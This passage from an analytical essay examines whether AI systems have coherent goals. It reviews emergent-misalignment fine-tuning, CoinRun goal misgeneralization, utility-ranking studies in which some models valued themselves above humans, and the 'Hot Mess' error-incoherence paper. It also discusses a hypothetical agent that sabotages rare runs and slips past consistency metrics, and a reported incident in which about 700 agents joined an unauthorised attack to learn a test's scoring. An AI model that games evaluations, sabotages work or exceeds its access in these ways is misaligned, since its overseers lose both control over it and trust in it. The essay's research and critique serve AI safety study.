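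Other sudden changes are harder to reconcile with the comparison. In the circuit network, a feature that appears in no knowledge atom, such as a lamp in the next room, has no effect on the answer. Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of questions for misaligned models, which should matter as little. On a scale from 0 to 100, the malice of the answers varied by 50 to 75 points on average depending on which tokens they added. They could predict part of this variation from the activations, so it was not pure chance. But the answers don't look like the best available compromise between the model's values.

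Values have no independent standard of correctness, as circuit problems do in Ohm's law, so a compromise between values is best only according to the weights that training produced. A model fine-tuned on insecure code might resolve conflicts between its values as smoothly as before and still recommend robbing a bank.

### Whether wider training helps

An obvious reply to these experiments is that a more varied training set would extend a goal description's range of validity. Results from CoinRun support this. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, replicated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level also learned to collect coins in the rest of it, so the goal description held well beyond the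 situations in the training set.

Varied training changes the network, whereas an approximate law comes to cover more cases without any change in the things it describes. The ideal gas law, for example, covers more cases when physicists find another gas that fits it, but the gas itself does not change. The agents trained with randomly placed coins were different agents, and "it is trying to get the coin" was a more accurate description of them than of the agents trained without that variation.

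Variety in training helps only if it separates the intended goal from others that would produce the same behavior. The original CoinRun levels differed in layout, enemies and obstacles, but the coin was always at the end, so these differences couldn't separate getting the coin from reaching the end. How much separation is needed depends on the task. When Langosco and colleagues enlarged the region of the maze that could contain the cheese, the agents still relied on location until the region was quite large.

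The evidence from language models is more mixed. Wang and colleagues realigned a misaligned GPT-4o with about 120 examples of secure code, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) argues that such quick realignment can be misleading. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment at once, largely because they differed in length from the bad ones. When the lengths were equal, the models could be misaligned and realigned repeatedly.

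Dubiński and colleagues found a more serious limit. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the usual questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

| Model | Insecure code in the mix | Misaligned, usual questions | Misaligned, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
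| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The ordinary conversations made the models safe on ordinary questions, but the models still gave misaligned answers to prompts that resembled code. Further training on up to 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code had the same result. So did training on requests that said the insecure code was for educational purposes. That version had seemed harmless in the original study, but GPT-4.1 trained on it gave misaligned answers when a question mentioned an educational purpose.

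In these experiments, the wider training replaced a general change in behaviour with one that appeared only in certain contexts, which ordinary tests are less likely to detect. Dubiński and colleagues knew to try Python strings because they knew what the bad examples looked like. A developer who doesn't know which bad examples are in the training data has no such hint about where the description "it is trying to be helpful" will fail.

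## Whether more capable systems become more coherent agents

The version of GPT-4o trained on poisonous fish recipes was harmless in most contexts and sometimes malicious in others. Many people who worry about advanced AI expect such inconsistency to disappear as systems become more capable. They predict that these systems will become coherent agents, whose choices across situations fit one stable ranking of outcomes. If they are right, attributing goals to models will become more accurate with each generation, and a capable system with the wrong goal will pursue it in every situation.

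### Paying to go round in circles

The best-known argument for this prediction starts from circular preferences. Suppose a software agent rents a server for a company. It prefers Oslo to Paris, Paris to Rome and Rome to Oslo, and will pay €1 for each move to a city it prefers. It starts with a server in Rome and €100.

| Offer | Agent's choice | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| Paris instead of Rome | moves | €99 |
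| Oslo instead of Paris | moves | €98 |
| Rome instead of Oslo | moves | €97 |

The agent is back where it began, but with €3 less. After 33 rounds it has €1 left. Philosophers and economists call this a money pump.

A system that decides by separate rules of thumb can easily have such preferences. Suppose it compares two cities on price, speed and reliability, and chooses the one that is better on more of the three.

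| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Oslo | Paris | Rome |
| Speed | Paris | Rome | Oslo |
| Reliability | Rome | Oslo | Paris |

Suppose Oslo beats Paris on price and reliability, Paris beats Rome on price and speed, and Rome beats Oslo on speed and reliability. A system that chooses whichever city wins on more criteria would prefer Oslo to Paris, Paris to Rome, and Rome to Oslo. A system that gives each city a total score would avoid this circle, because if Oslo scores higher than Paris and Paris scores higher than Rome, Oslo must score higher than Rome. Smolensky's harmony is a total of this kind, so a network built from soft constraints can rank options consistently, as long as its weights don't change between comparisons.

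According to the argument, developers and training will tend to remove behaviour that wastes resources, so capable systems should lose their circular preferences. By similar arguments about risky choices, such systems will act as if they maximised expected utility. Such an agent gives each outcome a number, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. If Oslo is worth 10, Paris 6 and Rome 0, it chooses Paris for certain (6) over an even chance of Oslo or Rome (5).

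John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit this pattern if and only if they meet four conditions. The preferences must be complete, meaning that given any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. They must be transitive, so an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Adding the same chance of some third outcome to both options must not reverse a preference. And no outcome may be so good or so bad that any chance of it, however small, outweighs everything else.

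### What the theorem leaves open

*Coherence Arguments*, a list of posts on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate took place, includes AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's defence of the argument and two well-known replies. One reply is Elliott Thornley's "There are no coherence theorems". Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns which preferences fit a formula, and it doesn't mention losing money. The argument for coherence also needs the premise that agents who violate the theorem's conditions will end up worse off by their own standards. Thornley thinks this premise fails for the completeness condition.

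Someone choosing between working as a nurse and working as a pilot may prefer neither job to the other. If they were indifferent, an extra €10 a month for nursing would make them prefer it. If it doesn't, their preferences have a gap. A trader might try to exploit this gap by getting them to swap the better-paid nursing job for the pilot's job, and then the pilot's job for nursing at the old pay, which would leave them worse off than when they started. They can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one they have already given up. This policy never requires them to act against a preference, since they didn't prefer nursing at the old pay to being a pilot. They therefore lose nothing, even though no utility function represents their preferences.

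A defender can answer that past refusals will settle more and more of the agent's choices, until it behaves as though it had a complete ranking. That may be true, but the ranking could depend on the order of the offers, so nobody could have used it to predict the agent's choices.

Training removes circular preferences only if they lower the system's performance during training. A language model rarely faces a series of trades in training, but circular preferences can hurt an agent even when no one is trading with it. For example, an agent that keeps switching back and forth between two program designs will never finish a long programming task. Developers who train agents on such tasks are therefore selecting against some kinds of incoherence.

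The other reply, Rohin Shah's "Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior", points out that any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that gives 1 to the exact sequence of actions the system takes and 0 to every other sequence. Even the agent that wasted €99 on servers maximises a function of this kind. MacDermott and colleagues met the same difficulty when they tried to measure goal-directedness.

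Predicting that a system will be coherent is informative only if the prediction limits what the system's utility function can depend on. If the server agent can care only about its money and its current city, the money pump shows that it has no consistent ranking. But if it can also care about the number of moves, the same trades might be just what it wants. It would be worth testing whether a short list of outcomes explains a capable system's choices in many new situations.

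### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model's choices fit a single ranking. They assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They gave 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Because a model may favour whichever option comes first, they asked each question in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so they used an algorithm to select those that would be most informative.

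They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing outcome x over outcome y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value. For example, suppose three outcomes have averages of 2, 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The formula gives an 84% chance of choosing the first over the second, 84% for the second over the third, and 98% for the first over the third. Someone who knows the first two figures can predict the last one, provided that the choices really lie on a single scale. How well the formula fits is therefore a measure of coherence.

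The larger models were more decisive, and the formula fitted their choices better. Mazeika and colleagues also checked sets of three outcomes for circular preferences. Choosing at random within each pair would produce a circle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns are circular. The rate was below 1% in the largest models. They conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and that these become more coherent with scale. Some of the values they found were disturbing, including cases in which a model valued itself above humans. When they retrained a model to share the preferences of a citizens' assembly, its political bias decreased, even in new scenarios.

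This is good evidence that a large model's answers to one kind of question fit one ranking. However, forcing a choice hides gaps in that ranking. The person torn between nursing and flying would also answer "A" or "B" if nothing else were allowed, and the formula would treat the result as a near tie. To detect a gap, researchers would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the tie breaks. Averaging over both orders also makes a model that always answers "A" look indifferent, because it chooses each outcome half the time, even though its answers don't depend on the outcomes.

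Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, examined how far such effects distort surveys of language models' cultural values. They tested whether the results describe the model or merely reflect the survey's design, whether a model that agrees with a culture on some issues also agrees with it on others, and whether prompts can reliably make a model adopt a culture's perspective. They concluded that these surveys are unreliable and recommended systematically checking whether results hold when the method changes.

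The two findings are compatible, because a model could rank outcomes consistently within each question format but differently across formats. The utility function would then be an approximate description that holds for only one format. Khan and colleagues studied cultural attitudes, not the 500 outcomes, so their work gives a reason to check whether the rankings change with format but doesn't show that they would. A direct check would fit the utilities in one format and use them to predict choices in another, ideally choices the model makes while doing a task. Huang and colleagues found a weak correlation between models' stated values and their decisions, which is a reason to expect the predictions to lose some accuracy.

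Another, simpler explanation of the effect of scale is that larger models know more about the world, and so about which outcomes people consider better. Someone who had read enough Victorian novels could rank 500 outcomes as a Victorian gentleman would, and would rarely put A above B, B above C, and C above A. The ranking would be real and would predict what the gentleman says, but it would reflect the character's preferences rather than the reader's.

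### Errors that vary between runs

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approached coherence from the opposite direction, by looking at models' mistakes. If a model does the same task many times and sometimes gets it wrong, its errors have two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how much individual results differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the variance summed over all the questions, divided by the total error summed over the same questions. A value of 0 means that every mistake recurs in every run, while a value of 1 means that the average result is correct and mistakes occur only when individual runs differ from it.

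They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion weights. The tasks were multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, programming problems that automatic tests could check, and safety questions, such as whether the model would accept changes to its objectives. They generally ran each task at least 30 times.

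Errors were more inconsistent on questions that led to longer reasoning. Those questions are also harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared different runs on the same question. Runs with longer reasoning than usual were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more inconsistent. The same pattern held for the number of actions in the programming tasks.

As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, their errors stayed as consistent or became less so, although the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models gave a similar result on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

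The researchers also trained small networks of 47,000 to 5 million weights to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. They wanted to know whether such a network first learns the right destination or how to keep moving towards a destination. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the destination first. However, these networks always took the most probable next step, so their variance is between starting points, not between repeated runs of one task as it is for the language models.

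Averaging the answers from several runs of o4-mini divided the variance by the number of runs without changing the bias. If a question has a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, averaging 32 runs would lower its error-incoherence from 75% to about 9%. But an agent that has already deleted a file can't go back and average over other attempts. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget also slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

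In a blog post about the work, Hägele and colleagues call it evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the coherent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still think AI systems might coherently pursue a badly chosen goal that developers did train for, and that researchers should worry relatively more about this risk.

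### How rare errors affect the score

This calculation, which is not in the paper, applies the paper's formula for programming tasks to a single test. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, a model that fails in a share *p* of its runs has an average result of 1 − *p*. That is *p* short of the target, so the squared bias is *p*². The variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The two add up to *p*, so the error-incoherence is 1 − *p*.

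| Share of runs that fail | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% |

Error-incoherence rises as failures become rarer, whatever causes them. An agent that sabotaged one run in a hundred, always for the same purpose, would score 99%.

With many tests, the error-incoherence score depends on how the failures are distributed. It is the chance that a model passes if we pick one of its failures at random and rerun that test. Suppose two models each take ten tests many times and fail 10% of the time overall. If one always fails the same test, it scores 0. If the other fails each test 10% of the time, it scores 90%. The score measures whether failures recur on the same test, not what those failures achieve.

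This weakens the result about scale. The larger Qwen3 models improved fastest on the hardest questions, where error-incoherence also tended to rise. Making fewer errors on each question would be enough to raise it, even if the kind of error stayed the same. The main multiple-choice results use a different measure of error, but the researchers got similar results with squared differences. With squared differences, a model that wavers between the right answer and one wrong answer again has an error-incoherence of 1 − *p*.

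The result about reasoning length holds up better against criticism. In the discussion under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), a post by the LessWrong writer RobertM, one commenter called this result trivially obvious because models make more mistakes on harder tasks. But if a model failed more often on every question, its error-incoherence would fall, and instead it rose. The models must therefore have failed some of the time on many of the harder questions, rather than every time on a few. Differences in error rate also can't explain the comparison of runs on the same question, because the longer and shorter runs were about equally accurate.

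It is less clear that long reasoning causes the inconsistency. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that, for many questions, a short argument could plausibly support only one answer, but a long argument could support several. Anyone who reasoned at length about such questions would then give more varied answers, so the result might reflect the questions rather than the models. Alternatively, being undecided might make a model both reason for longer and vary its answers. The experiment with reasoning budgets fits this explanation, because allowing models to reason for longer did not generally make their errors less consistent. But the companies don't publish how these budgets work, so it is hard to be sure.

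### Whether inconsistent errors mean inconsistent goals

RobertM objects that "incoherence" ordinarily means something like undermining one's own efforts, whereas *The Hot Mess of AI* measures only whether errors repeat. By this measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent. One of the paper's authors agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The later version of the paper uses "error-incoherence", though the abstract on the ICLR website still has "incoherence".

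A system can also make consistent errors without pursuing a goal. RobertM points out that the smallest networks in the imitation experiment had high bias because they couldn't follow the path, not because they were aiming somewhere else. The same is true of a language model that recalls a date incorrectly in every run.

Inconsistent errors don't rule out a goal either. Another commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that the best strategy in some games is to choose at random, so a perfect player would have highly variable results. This doesn't affect the experiments, since their questions had one correct answer and random guessing gained nothing. It would matter if someone applied the measure to negotiation or computer security, where being predictable is a weakness. The malicious models from the insecure-code experiments are a more worrying case. If such a model answered each question maliciously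 20% of the time, its error-incoherence would be 80%, yet researchers traced the malicious behaviour to a small number of features inside the network.

The score can also miss incoherence, because it compares attempts at the same task, not choices in different situations. A model could always give the same malicious answer when a question mentions fishing and the same benevolent answer when it mentions driving. Its error-incoherence would be zero, but no simple ranking of outcomes would explain both answers.

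The choice of tasks matters too. Hägele and colleagues believe the training objectives for their tasks were not meaningfully misspecified, so a model had little opportunity to show that it had learned to pursue the wrong thing, as the CoinRun agents did once the coin had moved. They expect that if the training objective is wrong, the resulting bias could dominate as models become more capable, because variance and the other sources of bias would shrink.

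David Johnston defended the paper's relevance in the comments. He argued that if a system's abilities carry over to new situations better than its intended goal does, it will know how to get what it is after, and its failures should be consistent. If its abilities fail first, there is no particular reason for its failures to be consistent. A large share of variance is therefore some evidence that abilities are failing first. Johnston thought the experiments provided only "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable AI, but that it was good to have found a way to study the question. That seems fair, though the agent that sabotages one run in a hundred shows that a competent system with a consistent purpose could also produce mostly variance.

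One of the paper's authors went further, arguing that trends measured in small systems have often continued in much larger ones and are a better guide to superintelligent systems than thought experiments. This is a good reason to make the measurements, but we could reliably predict how often errors repeat in larger systems without knowing what purpose those errors serve.

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes a way to distinguish three reasons an agent may fail. The agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, fail to look for information that was one step away, or weigh its values wrongly despite having all the relevant facts. Researchers could take tasks on which an agent failed and repeat the instruction just before the critical decision. If this doesn't help, they could offer the agent an easy way to ask for more information.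 Any failures that remain are probably due to its values. The post predicts that lost instructions account for most of the inconsistency in long tasks, but it reports no results. If the prediction is correct, the goal attribution "it is trying to follow the instructions" is valid only within a certain distance of the instructions in the text, and that distance can be specified.

### What loosely defined goals mean for risk

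According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who proposed the theory and co-wrote the paper, estimates a system's effective capability by multiplying its total capability by the fraction it applies coherently. In an invented example, a system with 100 units of capability that applies 20% of them coherently has an effective capability of 20, while a system with 10 units that applies 90% of them coherently has an effective capability of 9. A less coherent system can therefore be more dangerous if it is much more capable.

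It also matters whether the effects of separate failures add up or cancel out, and error-incoherence doesn't measure this. Suppose an agent does a task a million times, with a one-in-a-thousand risk of a harmful action in each run. Its error-incoherence is 99.9%. If each harmful action changes an account balance by €1 in a random direction, which is more like an industrial accident, the roughly 1,000 changes mostly cancel out and typically leave a difference of about €32. If the changes all go in the same direction, as in the pursuit of a goal, the difference is about €1,000.

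noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* relates that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 AI agents had joined one unauthorised attack, apparently to learn how the scoring of a test worked, so even loosely defined goals can lead to sustained and organised action.

Many accounts of AI risk assume that a system with almost any goal would benefit from money, computing power and access to other systems, and would therefore try to get them. This reasoning doesn't depend on the system having a single, precisely defined goal. The imaginary network that goes to doors in small mazes and to red things in large ones would benefit from a map in both. A system that switches between goals might likewise keep collecting whatever helps with all of them.

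Loose goals make some dangers less likely, but they are not a reliable safeguard. A plan that takes months needs later runs to continue what earlier runs began, and later runs may not do this if the system's aims depend on the wording of its input. However, an agent can write its plan in a file, which later runs can follow as an instruction. An agent with gaps in its preferences might also have no preference about being shut down, and so no reason to resist. But nobody has shown that the models' apparent ties in forced choices are gaps of this kind.

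The two kinds of failure also call for different precautions from developers. If errors vary from run to run, several copies of a model can vote on an action before anyone carries it out. If three copies each make the same harmful choice 10% of the time, independently of each other, at least two will agree on it in only 2.8% of cases. Voting doesn't help when every copy makes the same mistake, including when a feature of the input, such as a question's format, affects them all in the same way.

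### Predictions that would separate the views

People who expect coherence, people who expect a mess, and people who think goal attributions hold only within limits should expect different results from the next experiments. The table lists predictions that follow from each position, though its supporters have not necessarily made them in this form.

| Experiment | Capable systems become coherent | Failures remain inconsistent | Goals hold within limits |
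|---|---|---|---|
| Use a ranking from forced choices to predict actions in real tasks | Accurate, and more so in better models | Inaccurate in long tasks | Accurate only in similar contexts |
| Repeat a failed task without changing it | The same harm recurs | The model usually succeeds | The same harm recurs |
| Repeat a failed task with different wording or format | The same harm recurs | No systematic change | The harm often disappears |
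| Give newer models longer tasks | Errors become more consistent | Errors become less consistent | Consistency depends on how much the context changes |

The second and third experiments are the easiest to run, since developers already have records of failed tasks. Developers should choose cases in which the model fails often enough for repeated runs to be informative. A harmful action that occurs in one run out of a thousand will probably not recur in the next ten attempts, even if it serves a stable goal. In such cases researchers have to collect many failures and check whether those failures lead to the same result.

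For the last experiment, researchers should compare models with similar error rates. Otherwise, a better model's score will tend to rise simply because it fails less often. Hägele and colleagues did their work in the summer of 2025, and developers have since trained models to act for much longer without help. If the pressure to finish long tasks makes systems coherent, the effect should be easier to see in these newer models.

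METR has proposed something similar for real incidents. It wants AI companies to log misbehaviour by their agents and, in the most serious cases, to investigate which "motives" led to it and how training produced those motives, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Identifying a motive in this way attributes a goal to the agents. Investigators could test that attribution by putting the same agents in a situation where the supposed motive would lead to different behaviour, for example by showing them in advance how the scoring works, and checking whether they still attack.
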